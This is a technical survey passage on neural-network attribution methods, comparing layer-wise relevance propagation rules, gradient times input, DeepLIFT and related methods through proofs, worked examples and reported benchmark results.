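In medical imaging, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) tested heatmaps for a network that reads breast MRI scans. When masked regions were filled with a fixed intensity, the attribution methods looked about as good as random masking. Hiding regions from the network's attention mechanism, which leaves the image intact, separated them more clearly. The rankings still depended on the fill, on whether regions were deleted or inserted, and on whether the researchers counted the whole curve or only its beginning.

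Relevance propagation can lose under this kind of protocol. *MambaLIFT* (2026) introduces an attribution method for VMamba, an image network built without attention, and compares it with MambaLRP, a version of LRP for networks of this type. The study fixed the settings and the filling (mean color) before using the 1,000 evaluation images, combined both removal orders, and repeated the test with blurred filling. It ranked pixels by the absolute size of their scores, so the signs of LRP's scores could not give it an advantage. With mean color, MambaLIFT scored higher than MambaLRP in both configurations tested. As in 2015, the people who ran the test had designed the winning method. Blücher and colleagues consider this common practice unfortunate because most such papers report only a single setup.

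## Rectifier and saturating networks: when the basic rule equals gradient times input

The basic rule and gradient times input give exactly the same scores on a network whose only activation functions are rectifiers, provided each neuron's denominator includes its bias. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) proved this, and *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues, 2016) gave a second proof a few months later. Any gain from nonlinear propagation must therefore come from a different rule or a different kind of network.

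### The proof

Let $\delta_j = \partial f / \partial x_j$ be the derivative of the output with respect to the activation of neuron $j$. The proof that every neuron's relevance equals its activation times this derivative, $R_j = x_j \delta_j$, starts at the output and works down one layer at a time.

1. The output neuron's relevance is $f(x)$ by definition, and the derivative of $f$ with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds there.
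2. Suppose it holds for every neuron $j$ in some layer. The basic rule then sends neuron $i$, one layer down, the message
$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j} \, x_j \delta_j.$$
3. If neuron $j$ is active, the rectifier returns its input unchanged, so $x_j = z_j$. The two cancel and leave $x_i w_{ij} \delta_j$. If neuron $j$ is inactive, $x_j$ is zero and so is the message.
4. Backpropagation does the same, because the slope of a rectifier is 1 when it is active and 0 when it isn't. The derivative with respect to $x_i$ is therefore the sum of $w_{ij} \delta_j$ over the active neurons.
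5. Adding up the messages gives
$$R_i = x_i \sum_{j \text{ active}} w_{ij} \delta_j = x_i \delta_i,$$
which is the claim for the next layer down. Repeating the argument brings it to the inputs.

Here $f$ is the class score before any final softmax or sigmoid. The argument still holds with max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest of several activations, because both methods pass everything back to that activation.

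Shrikumar and colleagues state the result for piecewise linear activations in general, which is slightly too broad. Step 3 requires the ratio $g(z)/z$ to equal the slope, so every linear piece must lie on a line through the origin. Rectifiers meet this condition, as do variants with a small slope on the negative side. A function that rises linearly and then clips at 1 does not, because at $z = 2$ its slope is 0 and its ratio is 0.5.

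Kindermans and colleagues see the equivalence as support for the basic rule. For a given input, the set of active neurons is fixed, and the network behaves like a linear function plus a constant. The basic rule returns the terms of that function, so it validly decomposes what the network computes at that input.

### Biases and large stabilizers

The cancellation in step 3 fails if the denominator is not $z_j$. The formula in the 2015 image experiment by Samek and colleagues leaves the bias out of the denominator, so an active neuron multiplies the relevance it passes down by $z_j / (z_j - b_j)$. This factor differs between neurons, so it can change the ranking of the inputs.

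The denominator can also be negative if it omits the bias. For example, a neuron with contributions +4, +1 and −6 and a bias of +3 has a pre-activation of 2. Suppose its relevance is also 2. With the bias in the denominator, the inputs receive 4, 1 and −6, and the bias receives 3. Without it, the denominator is −1 and the inputs receive −8, −2 and 12. The inputs' total is now 2, so conservation holds, but every sign is wrong. This happens whenever a neuron is active only because of its bias.

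If the bias is included, the epsilon rule multiplies the relevance an active neuron passes down by $z_j / (z_j + \epsilon)$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, neurons with pre-activations of 2 and 20 keep 99.5% and 99.95% of their relevance, so the result is nearly equal to gradient times input. With $\epsilon = 100$, they keep 2% and 17%, so the second neuron's influence relative to the first is 8.5 times what it would be under gradient times input. These factors multiply from layer to layer, so a large $\epsilon$ gives more weight to paths through strongly active neurons. The result then differs from gradient times input even though the rule treats positive and negative contributions the same way.

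### Consequences for the 2015 image result

The epsilon rule slightly outperformed the alpha-beta rule in 2015, so the nonlinear split between positive and negative contributions can't explain relevance propagation's advantage over sensitivity analysis. Samek and colleagues expected the two rules to perform similarly with tuned settings.

With a small $\epsilon$, LRP differs from the 2015 sensitivity maps mainly because it multiplies by the pixel value, keeps the sign and adds up the three color channels instead of taking a norm. Gradient times input can do all of this. LRP did not exactly match gradient times input in the 2015 experiments, because they left out the biases, one of their two settings was $\epsilon = 100$, and the Caffe network also contains normalization layers, which the proof doesn't cover. One of these details may have helped LRP. But the 2015 result doesn't favor propagation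 as such, because the comparison didn't include gradient times input.

Multiplying by the input can also make heatmaps more sensitive to noise. Kindermans and colleagues trained a small rectifier network on handwritten digits from MNIST and added increasing amounts of noise to the images. Without noise, the basic rule gave the sharpest heatmaps, partly because the background pixels were zero and so received no relevance. As the noise increased, its heatmaps got worse, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. They judged this by eye and called the evaluation preliminary, but the reason is clear enough, since multiplying by the input carries its noise into the heatmap.

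Their theoretical objection applies to both methods. Suppose that input 1 contains a signal plus a disturbance, input 2 contains only the disturbance, and the model subtracts input 2 from input 1 to recover the signal. With a signal of 1 and a disturbance of 3, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. The relevance scores, 4 and −3, describe the subtraction exactly, but input 2 contains no signal, and the score of 4 for input 1 mostly reflects the disturbance. The gradient, (1, −1), also gives input 2 as much weight as input 1. Scores can therefore keep all the information about the computation and still be a poor guide to where the signal is in the data.

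### A network that saturates

The activation function makes a difference once it flattens out. Consider

$$y = \tanh(x_1 + x_2) + \tanh(x_3), \qquad x = (1.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5).$$

The first neuron has a pre-activation of 2, where the hyperbolic tangent is nearly flat, with a value of 0.964 and a slope of 0.071. The second has a pre-activation of 0.5, a value of 0.462 and a slope of 0.786. The basic rule replaces the slopes with the ratios of value to pre-activation, which are 0.482 and 0.924.

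The table compares both with two scores based on removing inputs, which here means setting them to zero. The leave-one-out score is the change in output from removing a single input. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages the change in output from adding an input over all possible orders of adding the inputs.

| Method | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.106 | 0.035 | 0.393 | 0.535 |
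| Basic rule (ratio) | 0.723 | 0.241 | 0.462 | 1.426 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.502 | 0.059 | 0.462 | 1.023 |
| Shapley value | 0.704 | 0.260 | 0.462 | 1.426 |

Gradient times input ranks input 3 first, although removing input 1 changes the output more. Its scores add up to little more than a third of the output, which is 1.426. The basic rule ranks the inputs correctly and its scores add up exactly to the output, but it gives input 2 four times its leave-one-out score. Input 2 adds almost nothing once input 1 has pushed the neuron into its flat region, yet the rule still splits the neuron's output in proportion to the inputs' contributions.

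Whether this is an error depends on what the basic rule is compared with. The leave-one-out scores of inputs 1 and 2 sum to 0.561, but removing both inputs together lowers the output by 0.964, which is the sum of their basic-rule scores. Compared with the Shapley values, the basic rule slightly understates input 2. So the basic rule preserves the saturated neuron's total contribution, which the slope loses, but not how the neuron's inputs depend on each other.

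The advantage also depends on the neuron having few inputs. If 100 equal contributions of 0.02 produce the pre-activation of 2, removing one of them lowers the neuron's output by 0.00144. Gradient times input predicts a drop of 0.00141, while the basic rule predicts 0.00964, nearly seven times the actual drop. Removing all 100 lowers the output by 0.964, which the basic rule predicts exactly, while gradient times input predicts only 0.141.

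### DeepLIFT: ratios relative to a reference

The ratio $g(z)/z$ stays bounded and positive for the hyperbolic tangent because that function is increasing and passes through the origin. The sigmoid, which runs from 0 to 1, equals 0.5 at zero, so at $z = 0.01$ its ratio is about 50 although its slope is only about 0.25. At $z = -1$ the ratio is negative even though the function is increasing. DeepLIFT avoids both problems by measuring changes from a reference input. Shrikumar and colleagues first presented the method together with their equivalence proof, and *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes the developed version.

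The user picks a reference, such as a black image, and runs the network on it once to record every neuron's reference values, $\bar z_j$ and $\bar x_j$. DeepLIFT then explains the difference between the actual output and the reference output, with separate rules for the two steps inside a neuron. For the linear step, input $i$ contributes $w_{ij}(x_i - \bar x_i)$ to the difference in pre-activation, and the bias cancels because it is the same in both runs. For the activation function, the Rescale rule uses the multiplier

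$$m_j = \frac{g(z_j) - g(\bar z_j)}{z_j - \bar z_j}.$$

Multipliers combine across layers as derivatives do in the chain rule. In a network with no biases and $g(0) = 0$, a zero reference input makes every reference value zero, so the multiplier equals the basic rule's ratio. For the sigmoid at $z = 0.01$ with $\bar z = 0$, the multiplier is 0.25, close to the slope.

The reference also helps with rectifiers. A single rectifier with a bias of −10 and an input of 10.1 outputs 0.1. Gradient times input gives the input a score of 10.1 and the bias −10, but at an input of 9.9 both scores are zero. DeepLIFT gives the input a score of 0.1, and this score grows smoothly from zero as the input rises above 10. LRP also gives 0.1 if the bias is left out of its denominator. With a zero reference, the two methods use the same factor for any rectifier in the first hidden layer whose bias is zero or negative,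 so omitting the bias, as the 2015 formula does, sometimes has the effect that DeepLIFT was designed to have.

A rectifier network can also saturate as a whole. The function $y = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$ stops rising once the inputs sum to 1. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the rectifier is off, so gradient times input and the basic rule give both inputs zero. The leave-one-out scores are also zero, since either input alone keeps the output at 1. With a zero reference, DeepLIFT gives each input 0.5, so it keeps information about the inputs' joint effect that gradient times input and the basic rule both lose.

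DeepLIFT's second rule for activation functions, RevealCancel, handles contributions that offset each other. Shrikumar and colleagues use a network that computes the smaller of two inputs as $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. With $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the output is 1. Gradient times input and the Rescale rule assign all of it to $x_2$, even though the output would be zero without $x_1$. RevealCancel separates the positive part of the rectifier's input (+3) from the negative part (−1) and averages each part's effect with and without the other. The positive part gets $\frac{1}{2}(3 + 2) = 2.5$ and the negative part gets −0.5. Subtracting these from the inputs' direct contributions, 3 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, leaves 0.5 for each input. Like the alpha-beta rule, RevealCancel treats positive and negative parts separately, but it calculates the size of each part's contribution from the activation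 function instead of fixing it in advance.

Their experiments suggest that this second idea mattered more than the ratio, at least on simple data. On MNIST, they erased up to 157 pixels, 20% of the image, to turn one digit into another, and measured the shift in log-odds between the two classes. RevealCancel did best, and replacing it with the Rescale rule on various layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients, which can also handle saturation, did about as well as gradient times input. They took this as a sign that saturation is uncommon on MNIST.

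They also planted binding patterns for two proteins in simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. When the task was to detect that both patterns were present, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule occasionally missed one of them. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer fixed this, but using it on every layer added noise, so they preferred the Rescale rule for the convolutional layers. These results come from the method's developers and from small networks. The digit test also sets pixels to zero, which is the same reference they gave DeepLIFT.

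### One formula and the Sensitivity-n test

Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, put these methods into one formula. Follow every path from input $i$ to the output, multiply the weights along it, and multiply by a factor $\rho(z)$ at each activation function it crosses:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar x_i) \sum_{\text{paths}} \ \prod w \ \prod \rho(z).$$

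Gradient times input sets $\rho$ to the slope $g'(z)$, the epsilon rule with a negligible $\epsilon$ sets it to $g(z)/z$, and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule sets it to the multiplier above (the first two use a zero reference, $\bar x_i = 0$). The formula holds for networks that don't multiply activations together. To program any of these methods, one only has to replace the slope of each activation function with $\rho$ in an ordinary backward pass.

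To compare the methods empirically, they defined a property called Sensitivity-$n$. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set of $n$ inputs, their scores sum to the change in output from setting them all to zero. When $n$ is the total number of inputs, this is completeness with a zero reference. Leave-one-out satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction.

No method that gives each input a single score can satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ unless the model is linear. In the hyperbolic tangent example, Sensitivity-1 requires scores of 0.502 and 0.059 for the first two inputs, which sum to 0.561, but Sensitivity-2 requires a sum of 0.964 because the inputs interact. Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how close each method comes. For each $n$, up to about 80% of the inputs, they drew 100 random sets of $n$ inputs per example and computed the correlation between the summed scores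 and the actual changes in output. They then averaged the correlations over a thousand examples.

They tested these networks:

| Data | Network | Activation functions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Two hidden layers of 512 neurons | Rectifier, tanh, sigmoid, softplus (one network each) | 97.9–98.1% |
| MNIST | Convolutional | The same four | 98.6–99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | Rectifier | 80.5% |
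| ImageNet | Inception V3 | As pre-trained | 95.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | Shallow network | Rectifier | 87.3% |
| IMDB film reviews | LSTM (a recurrent network) | Rectifier in hidden layers, plus multiplicative gates | 87.3% |

On rectifier networks, the epsilon rule matched gradient times input, as the proof requires. With sigmoid and softplus (a smoothed rectifier that is also nonzero at the origin), the rule failed to give meaningful scores, presumably because of the exploding ratio. On the shallow film-review network, all methods agreed and the correlation was close to its maximum for nearly all $n$, so the network was adding up the words' contributions almost linearly. Comparing attribution methods on such a model can't show that one is better than another.

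On the fully connected MNIST network with hyperbolic tangent activations, gradient times input came closer to leave-one-out than the other gradient-based methods did, although the ratio was expected to help with this function. This may be because, as in the 100-input calculation, removing one of a digit image's 784 pixels barely changes a neuron's input, so the slope at the current point predicts the effect well. For larger sets of pixels, Ancona and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP over leave-one-out, whose correlation fell steadily as $n$ grew in all their experiments.

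They found the same pattern when they used the sigmoid network and removed pixels from an image of a digit in ranked order. The leave-one-out ranking caused the faster change at first, and Integrated Gradients overtook it after about 20 pixels. Whether to use the slope or the ratio therefore depends partly on how much of the input one imagines removing. The pixel scale also affects these results. They coded the background as −1 and the pen strokes as 1, so "removing" a pixel turned it gray, and removing a background pixel changed the input as much as removing a pen-stroke pixel.

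### Smooth activation functions

The exact equivalence covers fewer and fewer networks. According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), smooth activation functions are the norm in modern architectures, and four of the six image networks in its tests use GELU or SiLU. Both functions multiply the pre-activation by a gate between 0 and 1. For SiLU the gate is the sigmoid $\sigma$:

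$$g(z) = z\,\sigma(z), \qquad \frac{g(z)}{z} = \sigma(z), \qquad g'(z) = \sigma(z) + z\,\sigma(z)\,(1 - \sigma(z)).$$

For SiLU, the ratio of output to input is the gate, and the slope is the gate plus an extra term. At $z = 2$ the ratio is 0.88 and the slope is 1.09. Both approach 1 for large positive $z$, so SiLU has no flat upper region like that of the hyperbolic tangent. The ratio and slope never differ by more than about 0.23, but they can have opposite signs when $z$ is negative, because the function dips below zero and rises again. At $z = -2$ the ratio is 0.12 and the slope is −0.09, so the two rules pass back opposite signs.

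Because these functions are zero at zero, the ratio stays bounded, unlike the sigmoid's. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that the ratio therefore needs no stabilizer, and shows that passing a neuron's relevance through the activation unchanged is the same as fixing the slope at the ratio. The earlier *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) also passed relevance through unchanged, but left for later study the possible drawbacks of doing so with GELU, which isn't strictly increasing. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) handled GELU's negative outputs by keeping only the positive contributions, which also changes how signs are treated. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) uses an adjustable gate, $\sigma(z/\tau)$, in the backward pass. At $\tau = 1$ this is exactly the ratio rule for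 SiLU. For rectifiers, the softened gate lets slightly inactive neurons contribute, which neither the gradient nor the basic rule does.

Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024), in *MambaLRP*, measured how much the choice matters. Mamba is a type of sequence model that, besides SiLU, contains gates and a memory component whose parameters depend on the input. They show that gradient times input violates conservation at a SiLU by exactly the extra term in the slope, and they restore conservation by holding the sigmoid constant, which gives the ratio rule. They then removed each of their three new rules in turn and scored the heatmaps by the area between the two perturbation curves, where higher is better:

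| Version | Film reviews (SST-2) | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Without the SiLU rule | 1.943 | 4.618 |
| Without the gate rule | 1.721 | 4.022 |
| Without the memory rule | 0.577 | 0.144 |

Dropping the SiLU rule lowers the score by about 2% on both tasks, while dropping the memory rule lowers it by 71% and 97%. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe all three rules as essential, but the SiLU figures hardly support that. Plain gradient times input scores 0.078 on the film reviews and −0.018 on ImageNet, about as badly as a random ranking, and almost all of this failure comes from the places where the network multiplies its own activations.

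## Normalization layers: ignoring the nonlinearity or expanding it

Like Mamba, many convolutional image classifiers of the early 2010s multiply their own activations. They do this in local renormalization layers, which scale a neuron's activation down when the neurons around it are strongly active. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) compares ignoring this nonlinearity with approximating it when relevance is passed back through such a layer. The networks, the images and the rules for the other layers stayed the same, so this tests nonlinear propagation more directly than the comparisons with sensitivity analysis, where several things change at once.

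### Deriving the rule

For a neuron with activation $x_k$, the layer returns

$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b \sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^2\right)^c}.$$

The sum runs over a group of $n$ neurons that includes neuron $k$ itself, and $b$ and $c$ are positive constants.

The 2015 rules apply to neurons that process each input separately, add up the results and then apply some function to the sum. Each term in the sum serves as the contribution of one input. A renormalized neuron has no such terms, because its output is $x_k$ multiplied by a function of all the activations in the group.

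The simplest way to handle the nonlinearity is to treat the denominator as a constant. All the relevance of $y_k$ then passes to $x_k$, and the neighbors get none, even if they are why $y_k$ is small. Binder and colleagues used this pass-through rule as their baseline.

Their alternative is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near one point by its value and derivatives there. It involves two points: the actual input $z_1 = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and an input $z_2$ at which only neuron $k$ is active and all its neighbors are zero. The derivative of $y_k$ with respect to a neighbor $x_j$ is

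$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{2bc\, x_k x_j}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}, \qquad j \ne k.$$

This derivative contains the factor $x_j$, so it vanishes at $z_2$. An expansion around $z_2$ would therefore give the neighbors nothing, just like the pass-through rule. Binder and colleagues expand around the actual input instead, use that expansion to approximate $y_k(z_2)$, and solve for $y_k(z_1)$:

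$$y_k(z_1) \approx \frac{x_k}{(1 + b x_k^2)^c} - 2bc \sum_{j \ne k} \frac{x_k x_j^2}{\left(1 + b \sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}.$$

The first term is what neuron $k$ would output on its own, and it is assigned to $x_k$. Each neighbor gets one term of the sum, in proportion to the square of its activation. These terms have the opposite sign to $x_k$ because the neighbors suppress neuron $k$. The neighbors therefore receive negative relevance from neuron $k$ when it supports the class, and positive relevance when it counts against the class, since suppressing it then helps the class. As $b$ or $c$ approaches zero, the layer stops normalizing and the rule becomes the pass-through rule.

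For example, if $b = 0.1$, $c = 1$, and a neuron with activation 2 has two neighbors with activations 1 and 2, its output is 1.053. The third row rescales the Taylor terms so that they conserve relevance.

| Method | Neuron itself | Neighbor at 1 | Neighbor at 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 1.053 | 0 | 0 | 1.053 |
| Taylor terms | 1.429 | −0.111 | −0.443 | 0.875 |
| Taylor terms, rescaled | 1.719 | −0.133 | −0.533 | 1.053 |
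| Gradient times input | 0.609 | −0.111 | −0.443 | 0.055 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.053 | −0.058 | −0.281 | 0.713 |

Before rescaling, the Taylor rule gives the neighbors the same scores as gradient times input. It differs only in the neuron's own score, for which it uses the output the neuron would have without neighbors. In this example, the gradient times input scores nearly cancel, so rescaling them to sum to 1 would give shares of 11, −2 and −8. With slightly stronger activations, they would sum to zero and the shares would be undefined. With $c = 1$, the Taylor terms never sum to less than half of the first term, so their shares stay bounded.

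The expansion also overstates the suppression. Removing both neighbors would raise the output by 0.376, but their terms add up to −0.554. When normalization is weak, a neighbor's effect grows with the square of its activation, and extending the tangent of a square back to zero gives twice the true change. The rule is therefore also a linear approximation, but of a single layer rather than the whole network. Higher-order expansions would reduce this error when normalization is weak, but Binder and colleagues left them to future work.

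### The test

They evaluated the heatmaps with a perturbation test that replaced single pixels with random colors. They measured the area under the curve of the class score (AUC), where lower is better. A first check used the pass-through rule on 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images. As expected, the class score fell fastest when they replaced the highest-scoring pixels first and slowest when they started with the lowest-scoring ones.

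With the epsilon rule ($\epsilon = 0.01$) in the other layers, the Taylor expansion lowered the AUC on CIFAR-10 from 37.10 to 35.47. With the alpha-beta rule ($\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$), it lowered the AUC from 56.13 to 53.82. Both are improvements of about 4%. Switching between the epsilon and alpha-beta rules changed the AUC by 18 to 19 points, roughly ten times as much as the Taylor expansion did.

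For ImageNet and MIT Places, they used 5,000 test images each and tried five settings in the other layers. The table shows how much the AUC changed when the Taylor rule replaced the pass-through rule, so negative numbers favor the Taylor rule:

| Rule in the other layers | ImageNet | MIT Places |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | −35.84 | −33.13 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.01 | −26.84 | −24.59 |
| Epsilon, ε = 100 | +8.47 | +5.34 |
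| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | +0.29 | −0.39 |
| Positive-only | +1.98 | −1.06 |

The expansion helped a lot with the two small stabilizers, hurt somewhat with the large one, and made little difference with the rules that separate positive and negative contributions. Binder and colleagues note that those rules produce smooth heatmaps and that a large $\epsilon$ also smooths out small contributions. This fits the pattern, since smoothing may remove the corrections for suppressing neighbors. But they did not test this explanation directly, and it doesn't account for the alpha-beta rule's small gain on CIFAR-10.

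The first two rows conflict with another table in the paper comparing the five settings. There, the expansion helped $\epsilon = 0.01$ more than $\epsilon = 1$, by 9.00 points on ImageNet and 8.54 on MIT Places. The figures above show gaps of the same size in the opposite direction, so one of the tables probably has two columns swapped. Either way, the expansion improved results for both of these small $\epsilon$ values by at least 24 points on both datasets.

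The rule in the other layers often mattered more than the treatment of normalization. On ImageNet with the pass-through rule, the rule with $\epsilon = 1$ beat the alpha-beta rule by at least 42.61 points, more than the expansion gained in any setting. On MIT Places, this lead was smaller than the expansion's largest gain. The positive-only rule trailed the alpha-beta rule by another 49 to 51 points on both collections. The bias toward smooth heatmaps that Song and colleagues found in removal tests does not easily explain these results, because the smooth heatmaps from the sign-splitting rules scored worst.

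Binder and colleagues give no error bars. This hardly matters for the largest gains, which appear on two datasets with thousands of images each. But the changes of +0.29 and −0.39 could easily be noise, and even the 4% gains on CIFAR-10 are hard to judge. For ImageNet and MIT Places, they report only differences, so it is unclear how large a gain of 35 points is relative to the total AUC.

The test supports taking the nonlinearity into account, at least when the rest of the network uses the epsilon rule with a small stabilizer. It doesn't show that relevance propagation keeps more information than linear attribution. The pass-through rule loses the influence of the neighbors, and the expansion takes its neighbor terms from the gradient, which already contains that influence. The comparison left out gradient times input, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement that method would have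 achieved by itself.

### Batch normalization

Image networks later moved from local renormalization to batch normalization, and the problem largely disappeared. Batch normalization subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $s$ and shift $t$. During training, the mean and standard deviation depend on the current batch of images, but afterwards they are constants, so the layer is linear. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore merge it into the neighboring layer without any expansion. If it directly follows a linear layer, the merged weights and biases are

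$$w'_{ij} = \frac{s_j w_{ij}}{\sigma_j}, \qquad b'_j = t_j + \frac{s_j (b_j - \mu_j)}{\sigma_j}.$$

When batch normalization follows the linear layer, merging the two leaves the basic rule's shares unchanged if the denominator omits the bias, because the factor $s_j/\sigma_j$ is the same for all inputs to neuron $j$ and cancels. When batch normalization comes before the linear layer, each input has its own factor, $s_i/\sigma_i$, so bypassing the normalization gives the wrong proportions. There is little reason to bypass it, since the merged network computes the same outputs as the original.

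However, the evidence that merging improves the heatmaps is weak. Guillemot and colleagues compared merging with bypassing by eye, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and looked for heatmaps that mark the parts a person would consider important. A network may rely on other features, so this comparison doesn't measure faithfulness. They preferred merging for convolutional networks. For fully connected networks with batch normalization, they found the heatmaps unusable with either method, although the networks classified at least 97% of the digits correctly.

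### Reuse in translation models

In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) used the Taylor rule to measure how much a translation model relies on the source sentence and how much on the words it has already produced. They applied the rule to the softmax in the transformer's attention layers, to layer normalization, and to residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

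In place of an input with a single active neuron, they used the zero vector as the second point. For a function $f$ with $n$ inputs, the contribution of input $i$ is then

$$z_i = \frac{1}{n} f(0) + x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

This formula assigns each input its gradient times its value, plus an equal share of the function's value at zero. It is exact for a residual connection because the function is a sum. When all $n$ scores are zero, a softmax returns $1/n$ for each, and the formula divides this amount equally among the inputs.

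Layer normalization is more difficult. It subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling every activation leaves the output unchanged (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). The products of activation and derivative therefore sum to zero, and the contributions sum to $f(0)$, which is the learned shift. If the shift is small, the basic rule divides by a number close to zero. This problem is milder in local renormalization because its denominator includes a 1.

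Voita and colleagues avoided this division by combining the expansion with the positive-only rule, which divides by the positive contributions alone. They had chosen this rule for another reason: in preliminary experiments, heatmaps did not look reasonable when positive and negative contributions had equal weight. But in Binder and colleagues' layer, the expansion's additions to the pass-through rule were the negative contributions, which the positive-only rule discards.

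On an English–French model trained on a million sentence pairs, Voita and colleagues found that the source's share of the relevance falls as the translation gets longer. It also drops sharply when the model receives the beginning of a random target-language sentence, even a single word or word piece. Models trained on more data relied more on the source. These findings are plausible, but Voita and colleagues didn't compare the Taylor rule with a pass-through rule, so it is unclear how much the measured shares depend on the choice of rule.

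Conservation matters especially for this use because the result is a proportion. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) object that this variant violates conservation where the transformer multiplies matrices and can become numerically unstable at the softmax. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* leaves the variant out of its comparison for similar reasons and notes that the variant enforces conservation artificially, by rescaling the relevances afterwards. Rescaling corrects only the total, so any distortion in how the earlier steps divided relevance between source and target remains.

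Achtibat and colleagues still use a first-order expansion for the softmax, but they treat the part that the inputs don't explain as a bias, which absorbs some of the relevance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) also presents the softmax rule as a local approximation around a reference point. For layer normalization, the field mostly went back to ignoring the nonlinearity. All three decomposition methods in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* hold the standard deviation constant, as *XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposed. This is essentially the treatment that did worse on local renormalization in 2016.

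## Positive-only rules and the loss of class information

The positive-only rule scored badly in the 2016 tests on networks with normalization layers. A more serious defect is that its heatmap for a deep network hardly changes with the class being explained. Gradient times input doesn't have this problem, so in this respect a nonlinear rule keeps less information than the linear attribution.

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, showed this on AlexNet, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, three image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They used the positive-only rule in every layer except the first, which needs a variant for pixel values, and computed four heatmaps per photograph. The first three each explained one of the three highest-scoring classes, and the fourth explained ten classes drawn at random from the top hundred. The four maps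 were almost identical. In photographs containing both a zebra and an elephant, the maps for "zebra" and "African elephant" each marked both animals.

Gu and colleagues attributed the loss of class information to the fact that only active neurons and the winners of max-pooling can receive relevance, and these neurons are the same whichever class one explains. This can't be the whole reason, because the gradient passes through the same neurons and still gives different maps for different classes. It does so because it keeps the negative weights, which positive-only rules discard.

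### Rank collapse

With the activations fixed, the rule for each layer is a matrix that multiplies the relevances from above, and the backward pass as a whole is the product of these matrices. Under the positive-only rule, none of the matrices has a negative entry. Take a layer with two neurons above and two below, and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.3 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first neuron sends 80% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 20% to the second. The other neuron sends 30% and 70%. Each column sums to 1, so the layer conserves relevance. Suppose that every layer has this matrix, and that all the relevance starts at the first neuron for class A and at the second for class B:

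| Layers passed | Class A | Class B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.30, 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.65, 0.35 | 0.53, 0.48 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.03 |

The difference after $n$ layers is $0.5^n$, and both maps approach (0.6, 0.4). The product of the matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. The choice of class can then change only the overall scale of the heatmap, which software usually removes before displaying it.

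Any two-neuron layer that conserves relevance multiplies the difference between the two classes' relevance by $a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the entries in the top row of its matrix. Without negative entries, $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1, so the difference can never grow, and it keeps its size only if the layer doesn't mix the neurons. The basic rule allows negative entries, so the difference can grow. For example, a matrix with columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5) also conserves relevance but doubles the difference, which reaches 32 times its original size after five layers. Signed relevance can therefore keep two classes distinguishable, although the same growth can amplify noise.

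Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, proved a general version for a sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit. The product tends to rank one unless the limit has a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Their proof follows the angles between columns:

1. Multiply the first $n$ matrices, starting at the input, and let $s_n$ be the smallest cosine similarity between any two columns of the product. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
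2. Multiplying by the next matrix turns each column into a sum of the old columns with non-negative weights. Such a sum lies inside the cone that the old columns span, so the widest angle can't grow and $s_n$ can't fall.
3. Since $s_n$ never falls and can't exceed 1, it converges.
4. If it converged to less than 1, some columns would stay apart, and further mixing would keep raising $s_n$ by a factor that stays above 1. It would eventually pass 1, which is impossible. Only the excluded matrices avoid this mixing, so in all other cases $s_n$ converges to 1.

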